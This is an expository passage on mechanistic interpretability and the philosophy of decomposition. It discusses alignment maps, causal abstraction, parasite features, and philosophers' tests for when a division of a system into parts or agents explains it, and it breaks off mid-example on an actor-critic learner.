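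The first stage is a version of Chalmers's argument about a system that records its inputs. Chalmers blocked that argument by giving each part its own region, but an unrestricted map can put the entire record into every part. The second stage resembles inventing Maria's first subagent and then choosing the second to produce the right total, and both require the theorist to know the answer already.

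The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and finding one could still be impractical. To test this, Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different complexity, beginning with the same-or-different task and a network with three hidden layers. With linear maps, the three-step algorithm fitted the earlier layers much better than the third, which seemed to show where the network makes its comparisons. With complex non-linear maps, it fitted all three layers almost perfectly. These maps also scored over 80 percent on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

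The next experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The model reads a sentence that introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". It has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. With non-linear maps, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100 percent on models with random weights.

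The maps could be simpler once a model had learned the task. The largest model began to learn it after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map, with eight layers, fitted the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training and even before it. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their fit improved roughly in line with the model's accuracy. This suggests that training does put something like the algorithm's variable into the network in an easily readable form. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally.

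### Perfect scores for models that fail

The theorem assumes a network that does the task correctly, but the experiments produced perfect scores for models that couldn't do it at all. Untrained models can't identify Juana, and the two smallest models never learned to.

In the theorem's sense, an algorithm is an abstraction of a network only if it matches the network both in normal running and after every swap. A failing model can't meet this standard with any map, because its wrong answers in normal running contradict the algorithm. Interchange-intervention accuracy, however, counts only the runs with a swap. In these runs, the map determines which activations go back into the network, and training can adjust the map until those activations produce the right name. The second stage of the proof works the same way and doesn't require the network to be right in normal running.

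The perfect scores for random models are therefore not examples of the theorem. They suggest that the map did the task and the rest of the model only turned the map's result into a word. A researcher can catch such cases by reporting the model's accuracy without swaps alongside its score with swaps, as Sutter and colleagues did. But this check doesn't help when the model does the task correctly by some other method.

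### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Forbidding complicated maps doesn't produce a unique answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for the researchers to list and test all the possible explanations. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

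A network could use several methods to detect when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check for "first but not second", check for "second but not first", and report whether either check succeeded. The two methods use different parts, since only the first method has a part that detects when both inputs are 1.

Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations from two directions. They first searched for *circuits*, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour when run alone, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates. A neuron that adds the two inputs, for example, has the value 0, 1 or 2. It can be read as an "or" gate if both 1 and 2 count as "on", or as an "and" gate if only 2 does. A reading counted only if the gates fitted together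 consistently throughout the circuit. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

They also worked in the other direction, choosing two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under swaps. They found 159 perfect mappings, excluding redundant ones. These included mappings for both algorithms, so the swaps didn't show which one the network used.

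Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. When a network was trained to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell with each added gate up to four, then showed no clear change. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall, since a network computing more gates should have fewer spare neurons.

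These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Adding a neuron that never affects the answer to a working circuit creates another working circuit, but it hardly changes the explanation of the network. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases where an explanation could fail. But the problem doesn't seem limited to toy tasks. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no working circuit or at least 3,209.

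Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should decide by choosing the smallest circuit, because one extra neuron may not be a good enough reason to reject a completely different explanation. They also suggest that uniqueness may not matter if all the explanations let us predict and control the network equally well. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but make the same predictions. An engineer may need nothing more, but someone who claims that a network contains a particular part still needs a reason to prefer that claim to a rival explanation without it.

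### Cheap implementation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and say that a network easily qualifies as implementing an algorithm. If a map matches an algorithm to a network, an experimenter can use it to find which changes inside the network will have the effects the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues think this is enough to say that the network implements the algorithm, though explaining the network's behaviour takes more.

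Their example is a different circuit for the same-or-different task. One part, D₁, records whether the first pair matches. Another part, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four pictures, and the circuit outputs D₂ without using D₁. Yet a reversible translation turns this circuit into the three-step algorithm. Let B₁ equal D₁, and let B₂ be "match" when D₁ and D₂ agree. To set B₁ to "match", an experimenter has to fix D₁ at "match" and rewire D₂ so that it depends only on the second pair. The interventions all give the correct results, but most people would deny that this circuit compares the second pair separately.

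Geiger and colleagues trace that reaction to what we want from an explanation. We have usually seen only a small sample of a system's behavior, and we want to know how it will handle other cases and how further training will change it. Suppose a child succeeds at the task with shapes and faces, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she really compares each pair and then compares the results, she should succeed with arrows too. If she fails, the three-step algorithm was a poor description of what she had learned.

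There is some evidence that good maps allow predictions like this in language models. Huang and colleagues (2025), cited by Geiger and colleagues, used linear maps to locate variables in language models and could then predict how well the models would do on altered versions of a task. For instance, a task about whether a price lies between two numbers might be altered by changing the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

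### Does prediction pick out the right parts?

An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. They trained maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with entirely different names. Even complex maps now failed on the model with random weights. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map scored fairly high. The maps for the random model had apparently depended on particular names, whereas the trained model had a variable that worked for names in general.

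Another of their experiments shows that success on new inputs isn't always enough. Let p, q and r be three facts, each about whether a pair of inputs matches. These two formulas always give the same answer:

(p and q) or (q and r)

q and (p or r)

Sutter and colleagues trained each network to use one of two formulas, so they knew which was right. With linear maps, the right formula scored perfectly, while the other scored about 75 percent in networks trained on the first formula and about 65 percent in networks trained on the second. Non-linear maps almost erased this difference, even on test inputs that weren't used to train the maps. A map can therefore work on new inputs of the same kind and still match a network to parts it doesn't use.

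Geiger and colleagues note that matching maps can be hard to find, and for one algorithm Sutter and colleagues got stuck at about 50 percent. But this difficulty does little to rule out wrong readings here, because the maps for the wrong formula were quite learnable.

The two formulas always agree, so behaviour on new inputs can't decide between them, but further training might. Suppose someone retrains both kinds of network to compute whether at least one of p, q and r is true. A network that already has q and "p or r" as its variables only needs to change how it combines them. A network that has "p and q" and "q and r" would also need to change its earlier layers, because both variables are false whether only p is true or nothing is, and the new task requires different answers in those two cases. It should therefore learn more slowly. If the linear maps predicted which network learned faster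 and the non-linear maps didn't, this would be good evidence for the criterion. Geiger and colleagues propose further training as a test but report no experiment of this kind.

### When linear maps mislead

Linear maps distinguished the two formulas, but researchers who use only linear maps can still find parts that a network doesn't use, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows.

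A simplified version of their main example uses two numbers inside a language model. The first, g, is −1 when the subject of a sentence is a man and 1 when it is a woman. The second, n, makes the next verb singular when it is negative and plural when it is positive. The model ignores g when it chooses between "is" and "are", as it should. Now consider this reversible linear map:

u = g, w = n − g

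For a sentence about one man, g and n are both −1, so u is −1 and w is 0. An experimenter replaces u with 1, its value in a sentence about a woman, and translates back. Since n = w + u, n is now 1 and the verb becomes plural. The map combines a number that distinguishes the inputs with one that controls the output, so the model appears to make verbs plural after feminine subjects, although it never connects the two numbers. The paper calls such a combination a *parasite feature*.

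Sutter, Yao and their co-authors found this parasite in a real Pythia model, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They also proved that parasites exist under fairly general conditions for linear maps and under stricter conditions for rotations. The gender example is easy to expose without swaps, because the model normally continues "the woman next to the counter" with "is".

The second example is addition, where the model's normal answers don't show how it computes them. People add 27 and 64 by adding 7 and 4, writing down 1 and carrying 1 to the tens column. If Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, does the same, it should have a variable for whether to carry. Replacing that variable's value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one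 that worked well on test problems.

The researchers tested whether the model relied on this variable by removing the two dimensions of activation that the map had used. The model's accuracy at addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1 percent on average. The supposed carry therefore seems to play little part in how the model adds. The researchers note that this isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. But they could also use the same difference between inputs to change the answers by amounts other than ten, which is hard to reconcile with the variable being a genuine carry.

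The parasites are a problem for Geiger and colleagues' reply if generalisation means only success on new examples of the same task, because the addition map passed that test. A harder test would be whether the same map works on three-digit sums or sums written out in words.

Another option is to restrict the maps further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which compares the workings of different networks, uses linear maps that cannot amplify the activations. This would exclude a map that turns a faint difference between inputs into a large change in the output, but not every parasite, because rotations don't amplify.

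The parasite paper also describes what a genuine variable looks like. The researchers moved the activations of test sentences to many points and recorded which verb the model produced at each. For ordinary singular and plural subject-verb agreement, the activations of unaltered sentences already lay in the region that produces the verb form matching their subject. In the two parasite cases, the unaltered inputs fell into two clear groups, but both groups lay in a region where the model's output stayed the same. The difference between the groups affected the output only when an experimenter used the map to push the activations somewhere else.

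## What makes a decomposition explain something?

Biologists and psychologists were dividing systems into parts long before neural networks existed, and they too could find more divisions than they needed. Philosophers who studied their work have proposed tests for telling a division that explains something from one that merely fits. They were thinking mostly of hearts, brains and machines, but some of their tests also identify the invented subagents and parasite features described in the last two sections.

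### Simpler parts, more organisation

The philosopher Robert Cummins distinguished two ways of explaining what something can do. One is to apply a general law. For example, a cork rises in water because it weighs less than the water it displaces, and the law behind this holds for everything under water. The other is to analyse the capacity into further capacities that produce it when exercised in the right order.

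*Functional analysis* (Cummins, 1975) gives the example of an assembly line. The line can make a product that no single worker could make, because each worker completes one task and the tasks follow a fixed order. A worker can do many other things, but his function on the line is whatever he does that helps explain how the line makes the product.

Cummins then tried out a deliberately silly analysis. Each part of a mammal's circulatory system makes its own sound, and the sounds combine into a "circulatory noise". The heart makes the noise throb, and changes its tempo by beating faster or slower. All of this is true, but it seems a poor reason to say that the heart's function is to make a throbbing noise. Cummins's answer was that the interest of an analysis is roughly proportional to three things:

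1. how much less sophisticated the parts' capacities are than the capacity of the whole
2. how much they differ from it in kind
3. how complex the organisation is that connects them

The more the parts differ from the whole, the more organisation it takes to produce the whole from them. Analysing the circulatory noise into smaller noises explains little, because small noises add up to a bigger one with hardly any organisation. An analysis of how a computer solves logic problems by storing ones and zeros explains a great deal.

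Homuncular functionalists also want the parts to be simpler than the whole and different from it, but Cummins made this a matter of degree. He admitted that he could draw no sharp line: "This may be philosophically disappointing, but there is no help for it." A theory in which dogs and their neurons both predict rewards would therefore explain less when it moves from the dog to its neurons, but it could still count as an explanation.

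A common objection is that his account admits too many analyses, because the theorist may choose any capacity to analyse. A tumour attracts blood vessels, sheds cells and evades the immune system, and these activities together explain its capacity to kill. The parts are simpler than the whole, they differ from it in kind, and their organisation is elaborate. His account therefore seems to imply that the blood vessels have the function of helping to kill the patient.

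McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, suggests adding a condition about history, so that a part's function depends on how it came to be there. Cummins had rejected this because, if flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, we would still say that their wings enable them to fly, and biologists would still want to know how. McClamrock replies that Cummins misrepresented how biologists use functions in evolutionary explanations. The tumour objection counts more against Cummins's theory of functions than against his test for explanations. History may well determine what a part is *for*, but the analysis of the tumour explains how tumours kill, which a doctor would want to know.

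An elaborate flow chart with very simple boxes scores well on Cummins's three criteria even if the system works in some other way. Cummins required a good analysis to account adequately for the capacity, but the criteria don't help anyone find out whether it does.

### Strong links inside, weak links outside

*Near-decomposability* is the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's term for a system's property of having strong interactions within its parts and weak interactions between them. *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) analyzes what follows when the links between blocks of variables are weak. One example is a building that loses no heat to the outside. The walls between its rooms insulate well, but the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate poorly.

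Suppose cubicles 1 and 2 share one room, and cubicles 3 and 4 share another. Each row of this table gives a cubicle's temperature an hour from now as a weighted average of the present temperatures.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next x₁ | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Next x₂ | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Next x₃ | 0.01 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Next x₄ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.59 |

The cubicles start at 30, 10, 12 and 8 degrees. An observer who knows only about the first room ignores the weak links and uses weights of 0.60 and 0.40.

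| Hours | Cubicles 1 and 2, predicted from their room alone | Cubicles 1 and 2, actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0 and 18.0 | 21.8 and 18.0 |
| 2 | 20.4 and 19.6 | 20.2 and 19.4 |
| 50 | 20.0 and 20.0 | 16.8 and 16.8 |

For a few hours, you can predict a room's temperatures well from that room alone, but eventually enough heat leaks through the wall to affect the prediction. By then the two cubicles in each room have the same temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough. If A and B are the average temperatures of the rooms, the next value of A is 0.99A + 0.01B.

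Ando and Simon showed that this holds generally when the links between blocks are weak enough. The system then behaves like a set of independent blocks plus a simpler system with one variable for each block. *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) describes the first phase in terms of the table of weights. Multiplying the table by itself a few times makes the rows within each block nearly identical, which here means that cubicles in the same room have nearly the same temperature. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) showed that the approximation's accuracy depends on the strongest coupling between blocks and on properties of the blocks themselves.

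The test rules out dividing the building in the wrong place. Suppose someone treats cubicles 1 and 3 as one part and cubicles 2 and 4 as the other. Using the first pair alone, they would predict that cubicle 1 cools from 30 to 29.8 degrees in an hour, but it actually cools to 21.8.

Simon expected nature to contain many nearly decomposable systems, and told a story about two watchmakers to explain why. Both make watches with a thousand parts and sometimes have to stop to take orders. One builds stable units of ten parts and then combines the units. The other's watch falls apart if he stops before finishing it. If each added part carries a 1 percent risk of interruption, the first watchmaker finishes a given unit about nine times in ten, while the second finishes a watch about once in 23,000 attempts. Complex organisms should likewise evolve sooner if they can form from stable parts.

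Even if evolution favours building organisms out of separable parts, parts that evolve together can lose their independence. For example, some flowering plants now depend on a particular kind of insect for pollination, and some of those insects feed only on those plants.

*Simon on complexity* (2013) raises another difficulty, caused by non-linear systems. In a chaotic system, small differences in starting conditions can lead to large differences in outcome. If a disturbance doubled every hour, one that began at 0.01 would exceed 1 after seven hours, so even a weak link between parts could soon ruin predictions based on one part alone.

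Linear systems also pose a problem, because the strength of the links depends on which variables someone chooses. Let d₁ be the difference x₁ − x₂, and let d₂ be x₃ − x₄. In the building above, A + B never changes. Each hour, A − B shrinks to 98 percent of its previous value, d₁ + d₂ to 20 percent, and d₁ − d₂ to 18 percent. These four quantities don't affect one another at all, so they pass Simon's test better than the rooms do. But none of them is a place in the building, and changing d₁ − d₂ alone would require adjusting the temperature of all four cubicles. An alignment map uses the same freedom to choose variables in a neural network.

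### Looking for the parts

We can find out whether a division is true only by looking for its parts in the system. *Discovering Complexity* (1993), by the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, describes how scientists do this. They first guess that a few tasks, with little interaction between them, add up to what the system does. They then try to *localise* the tasks by finding components that carry them out. A component may be spread through the system.

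Bechtel and Richardson regard both steps as rules of thumb that can fail. In the opening chapter, *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, they argue that scientists need such rules because they can't examine every possible theory. Assuming that parts are separate can save a lot of work. For example, a biologist describing ten genes with two variants each in a population needs only ten numbers if the genes are inherited independently, but may need 1,023 if they aren't, because every combination of variants can have its own frequency.

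Localisation rules out some impressive theories. In 1842, the chemist Justus Liebig proposed a complete set of the chemical changes by which animals use food. He worked only from the composition of food and waste, and assumed that animals merely break food down. His theory had the simple steps and elaborate organisation that Cummins's criteria favour, but it was wrong about animals, because the physiologist Claude Bernard later showed that they also build up substances they need.

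Looking inside a system can also give the wrong answer. The psychologist Richard Gregory warned against inferring a part's function from the fault that appears when it is removed. In his example, a radio starts to hum when someone removes a resistor, and he might conclude that the resistor is a hum-suppressor. Bechtel and Richardson recommend interfering with the system in several ways and explaining how its parts interact when it works normally.

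Bechtel and Richardson also think that a failed decomposition can be informative. A scientist might begin by assigning a whole ability to one component, as the surgeon Paul Broca did when he placed articulate speech in an area at the front of the brain. Carl Wernicke then divided language into several tasks and placed them in different areas. Further research may reveal so much feedback between the components that nobody can say what one does without describing the others. Bechtel and Richardson call the result an *integrated system*. Scientists would not have discovered this dependence without first trying to separate the parts.

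Connectionist networks are a hard case for this approach. *Discovering Complexity* discusses them in a late chapter on "emergent" phenomena in interconnected networks. Such a network's behaviour may depend on the pattern of connections among all its units, with no unit performing a recognisable piece of the task. A scientist could then describe the mechanism completely without finding any division of labour among its parts.

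Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, is more hopeful. He describes a system that Jacobs, Jordan and Barto built from three small networks and a fourth that selected which of them should respond. The system learned to identify either a letter or its location. During training, one network took over the "where" task and another, with an extra layer of units, took over the "what" task, although nobody had assigned them these tasks.

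Other networks show how easily researchers can infer too much separation. Suppose that damage to one part of the brain impairs people's ability to sound out words but not their ability to recognize whole words, while damage to another part does the reverse. Psychologists call this a *double dissociation*, and have often concluded from it that the brain has two separate pathways. But damage to a single connectionist network can produce the same pattern. Bechtel accepts that the pattern doesn't prove there are separate pathways, but argues that it arises because different parts of the network do different work.

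Bechtel makes a similar argument about the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. Two hinged arms spin with the engine's flywheel. When the wheel speeds up, the arms swing outward, which partly closes the steam valve and slows the wheel down. The philosopher Timothy van Gelder contrasted this device with an imaginary computer program that would control the valve in separate steps, and thought only the program contained homunculi. Bechtel replies that Watt's device also has parts with different jobs, though not the jobs a programmer would have listed in advance. The arms turn the wheel's speed into an angle, and the linkage uses the angle to set the valve.

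Some philosophers think that decomposition cannot explain strongly connected systems at all. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that neuroscientists already have explanations that involve neither decomposition nor localisation. *Getting over Atomism* argues that the complexity of such systems refutes a strong notion of decomposition but not a weaker one, and so does not show that explanation by parts has failed. The weaker notion seems to be enough for the monkey's visual system. Bechtel describes this system as having 32 regions joined by about a third of the possible connections, yet recordings suggest that some regions mainly process colour and others shape or movement.

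### Changing the part and changing the whole

The philosopher Carl Craver tried to say exactly when a part belongs to the mechanism behind a particular behaviour. Craver, in *Role functions, mechanisms, and hierarchy*, had already added to Cummins's account that the parts of a mechanism act in particular places, at particular times and at particular levels. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), he proposed a test that he called *mutual manipulability*. A component is relevant to what the whole does if:

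1. it is a part of the whole
2. some change to what the part does would change what the whole does
3. some change to what the whole does would change what the part does

If an experimenter disables a rat's hippocampus, for example, the rat has trouble finding its way through a maze it has learned. If she instead has the rat run the maze, cells in its hippocampus change their activity. The hippocampus therefore passes the test in both directions.

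The third condition excludes parts that merely keep the system going. Stopping a man's heart would stop him from doing a crossword, but starting a crossword hardly affects his heart. Mental effort can raise the pulse a little, though, so the experimenter still has to decide how large a change counts.

The same condition rules out the parasite feature that seemed to let a subject's gender control the verb. If an experimenter makes the model switch from "is" to "are" in the ordinary way, by giving it a plural subject of the same gender, the value that records gender doesn't change. The false "carry" in the addition task would be harder to rule out this way, because it differs between sums that need a carry and sums that don't.

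However, it is often unclear what it means to change the whole in order to change a part. Putting the rat in a maze sends signals to its eyes, the signals reach the hippocampus, and the hippocampus helps to produce the running. The maze affects the behaviour through the part by ordinary causes, and nobody has acted on the whole separately from its parts. The experiment is still useful for checking that the part is active when the whole does the task, even if it doesn't really show the whole influencing the part.

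Passing the test also doesn't show what a part does. Gregory's resistor passes, since removing it makes the radio hum and switching the radio on sends current through it. The resistor is therefore a working part of the radio, but it isn't a hum-suppressor.

### Patterns that shorten the description

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. He allowed the description to contain errors, as long as it is still worth having after accounting for the work of correcting them or the harm of tolerating them.

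He illustrated this with pictures made of 900 dots. A program printed black and white stripes, then flipped some of the dots at random. Listing every dot takes 900 *bits*, or yes-or-no answers. Describing the stripes takes only a few, but a full description must also identify the flipped dots. If the program flips a proportion q of them, an efficient code needs about

900 × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)]

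bits for the corrections. That is about 73 bits when q is 1 percent, 422 when it is 10 percent and 730 when it is 25 percent. At 50 percent, the corrections take all 900 bits and the stripes no longer save anything, even though the program started with them.

This test rules out the invented subagents that order Maria's dinner, because describing the two subagents takes twice as many numbers as describing her and predicts nothing more. It also rules out the unrestricted alignment maps that can be used to find any algorithm in a network, at least if the map counts as part of the description. Such a map may need a separate entry for every possible input, which would make it as long as the list it was supposed to replace.

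Dennett's test works less well for choosing between short descriptions. He imagined two observers who see different patterns in the same data, each with its own share of errors. If both patterns predict well enough for the effort they take to use, he thought, there may be no further fact about which is right. He was mainly interested in beliefs, which he took to be patterns in behaviour, but a theorist who wants to know what is inside a system needs to include its inner workings in the data.

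### One program, two divisions

A program that finds the difference between the largest and smallest numbers in a list is a convenient example for all five tests. The good division has a largest-finder, a smallest-finder and a subtractor. A trivial division has a "booster" that always answers 100 and a "corrector" that answers whatever brings the total to the right number. For the list 14, 3, 27, 9, the corrector answers −76, so the total is 24.

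The original program contains no booster or corrector, but an engineer could build a machine with both. Its booster would supply 100 whenever a question arrived, and its corrector would work out the rest from the list.

| Test | Finders and subtractor, original program | Booster and corrector, original program | Booster and corrector, machine built that way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummins's criteria | Passes: each part has an easier and different job | Fails: the corrector has to work out the range itself | Fails for the same reason |
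| Near-decomposability | Passes: each finder works alone and passes on one number | Has no variables to measure | Passes: the parts don't affect each other |
| Localisation | Passes: each finder has its own memory | Fails: there is nothing to find | Passes |
| Mutual manipulability | Passes: changing the stored largest number to 30 changes the answer to 27, and a question sets the finder working | Fails: there is nothing to change | Passes: raising 100 to 110 adds 10 to the answer, and a question switches both parts on |
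| Real patterns | Passes: "largest minus smallest" replaces a huge table of answers | Fails: it makes that rule longer | Fails if the data are only the answers |

No test supports dividing the original program into a booster and a corrector. In the purpose-built machine, the tests give different results because localisation and mutual manipulability check whether the parts exist and matter, while Cummins's criteria measure how much of the ability the parts explain. The booster and the corrector are real parts of this machine, so an engineer repairing it would need to know about them. But someone who wants to know how the machine finds a range learns almost nothing from the division, because the corrector still does all the range-finding.

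Watt's governor does well by Cummins's criteria, and an engineer can identify each part and bend it to see what happens. It does less well on near-decomposability, because the arms follow the wheel's speed from moment to moment and she couldn't predict their movement for long from the arms alone. Near-decomposability therefore seems more useful as a measure of how easily one can study the parts separately than as a requirement for every explanation.

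A division can also pass Dennett's test but fail localisation. Sorting the list and subtracting the first number from the last gives the same answers as "largest minus smallest", and the rule is about as short. If the data are only the answers, this rule passes the test as a description of the original program, even though that program never sorts anything.

### Can several divisions be right?

How well a division explains something depends partly on the question. Some neuroscientists use deep neural networks, which have several layers between input and output, as models of vision. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues argue that whether such a network explains "vision" is a badly posed question, because an explanation of how people recognise objects may not explain how they see colour. Neuroscientists use many models of a nerve impulse for the same reason.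 One model describes the structure of the channels in the cell's membrane and another gives equations for the voltage across it, but neither explains the impulse completely.

Dividing the circulatory system by the sounds its parts make can be useful to a doctor who hears an odd heart sound and wants to know which part is making it. For another purpose, she might divide the system by each part's role in moving blood. Cummins allowed for this, since he held that a part has a function only relative to an analysis of some capacity. Similarly, a worker's skill can be irrelevant to one of an assembly line's products and essential to another.

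The two-room building also has two good divisions. Someone deciding where to put a heater should think in terms of rooms. Someone who wants to know how long the whole building will take to reach an even temperature can use the four independent quantities, of which A − B will take by far the longest to disappear. Either description can be worked out from the other, so they always agree about temperatures. Pairing cubicle 1 with cubicle 3 is a bad starting point for both purposes.

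A division can therefore be useful for some purpose without being true. Colaço and colleagues recommend asking which features of a model its users attribute to the brain, then checking whether the brain has them. They cite an experiment by Sexton and Love that tested whether successive layers of a network correspond to successive areas of the visual system. The experimenters fed recorded brain activity into the network's layers. Even activity from early visual areas supported the network's performance only when they matched it to a late layer. This result counts against the proposed correspondence, though the network may still be useful in other ways.

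Two divisions compete only when they give different answers to the same question. Someone who just wants to use the number program can think of it equally well as sorting the list or as looking for the largest and smallest numbers. But if the program gets its answers by sorting, there should be a sorted list in the computer's memory at some point, and an engineer who can read the memory can check.

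## When does calling a part an agent add to calling it a mechanism?

The largest-finder in the number program is a real part, and an engineer can predict its output from the fact that it keeps the larger of two numbers at each step. She could also describe it as a small agent that wants the largest number and believes it has found it. Nothing the part does would contradict this description, but it would add nothing to her predictions. So a division can pass every test for a good division into parts without being a division into agents.

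### Thermostats and light switches

*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) distinguishes between when it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a machine and when it is useful. Doing so is *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is *useful* when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

McCarthy's simplest example was a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too hot. He credited it with three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and with one goal, that the room should be OK. He did not credit it with an opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo, or with beliefs about its own beliefs. He considered this description legitimate but admitted that it was unnecessary, because people can understand thermostats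 without it.

He did see a modest gain, which is that the same beliefs and goal fit all thermostats even though they measure temperature in different ways. But the description "a switch that turns the heat on when the room is cold" also fits them all, and it mentions no beliefs.

Calling a machine an agent is more useful when the machine is complicated. McCarthy discussed time-sharing systems, which divide one computer's time among many users. If the system won't run a user's program, a technician might guess that it believes the user doesn't want to run it, has just run it, or has used up his quota. The technician can often test these guesses while knowing very little about the code, which other people may have written years earlier.

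Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, gave the example of a light switch. We could treat it as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, and flicking the switch would be our way of telling it what we want. Shoham called this view coherent but said that it "does not buy us anything", since we already have a simpler description of how the switch works. He asked for three things before anyone calls part of a machine a belief:

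1. a precise theory of belief that roughly matches the ordinary use of the word
2. a demonstration that the part obeys the theory
3. a demonstration that the theory does real work in analysing or designing the machine

Without these, he wrote, an engineer might as well call the part "F112".

Shoham's example of success was the use of "knowledge" in computer networks. Engineers found themselves reasoning that one processor would not send its next message because it knew that another processor didn't yet know the network was working again. Researchers made this precise by defining a processor as knowing a fact if the fact holds in every state of the network compatible with the processor's present state. For example, a processor doesn't know that the network is up if its memory would be the same whether the network was up or down. If it has received a signal that could arrive only when the network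 was up, it knows that the network has been up.

This definition let researchers prove that networks would behave in certain ways. They could have replaced every use of "know" with a statement about the states of processors, but those statements would have been too complicated to think with. However, the definition implies that a processor knows everything that follows from what it knows. This does no harm when the reasoning is easy, but it makes the definition useless for studying secret codes.

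Shoham accepted that on his view, "agenthood is in the mind of the programmer". Calling a switch an agent could be useful to a child but not to an electrician. Finding out whether a brain or a program contains subagents requires a test that depends more on the system and less on the observer.

### Would it act differently if its actions did something else?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count a system as an agent if it would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as any plug, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not change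 if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of a row of three. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75 percent of the time and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and on the left otherwise. An experimenter can test whether the mouse is an agent as follows, letting it learn from repeated trials after every change:

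1. She observes the mouse's policy. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3, so the mouse goes right.
2. She changes how the world works. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse goes left. If she leaves the cheese alone but makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side, it also goes left. Its policy therefore responds to both the cheese and the ice.
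3. She makes the chance of getting cheese independent of the mouse's position, then changes the ice again. The mouse no longer adapts to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.
4. She makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, then moves the cheese again. The mouse no longer adapts to the cheese either, so it had been adapting because of what its choice would bring about.

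Step 4 is needed to rule out a mouse that simply turns towards the smell of cheese, because that mouse would keep turning even when its choice made no difference.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their full procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, mainly that the experimenter can change every relevant relationship and that agents find out about the changes and always choose the best available policy.

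McCarthy's thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But a designer who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Likewise, a neural network whose weights no longer change after training is generally an agent by this definition only when combined with its training process. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a discovery about simple agents, which often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

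They prefer their definition to one that counts a system as an agent if describing its goal shortens the description of its behaviour, which is close to Dennett's test for real patterns. When a mouse makes only one choice between left and right, the description of its behaviour is already as short as it can be, so mentioning a goal can't shorten it. The shorter-description test may also count the rock as an agent, since the goal of blocking the pipe perfectly fits what the rock does.

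### An actor and a critic

Kenton and colleagues also apply their test to a two-part program that uses *reinforcement learning*, meaning that it learns from rewards which actions to take. The *critic* estimates the reward for each possible action, and the *actor* uses these estimates to choose one. The actor's score is the critic's estimate Y for the chosen action. The critic's score is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward, so the critic scores highest when its estimate equals R.

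Suppose going left brings a reward of 1 and going right brings 3, and the critic has learned both values. The actor goes right. Now an experimenter swaps the two rewards and lets only one part adapt at a time:

- If she freezes the critic, its estimates are still 1 and 3. The actor keeps going right and still scores 3, even though the actual reward is now 1. The critic's score falls from 0 to −4.
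- If she freezes the actor's rule, which is to take the action with the higher estimate but occasionally try the other, the critic learns the new rewards and changes its estimates to 3 and 1. The same rule then sends the actor left.

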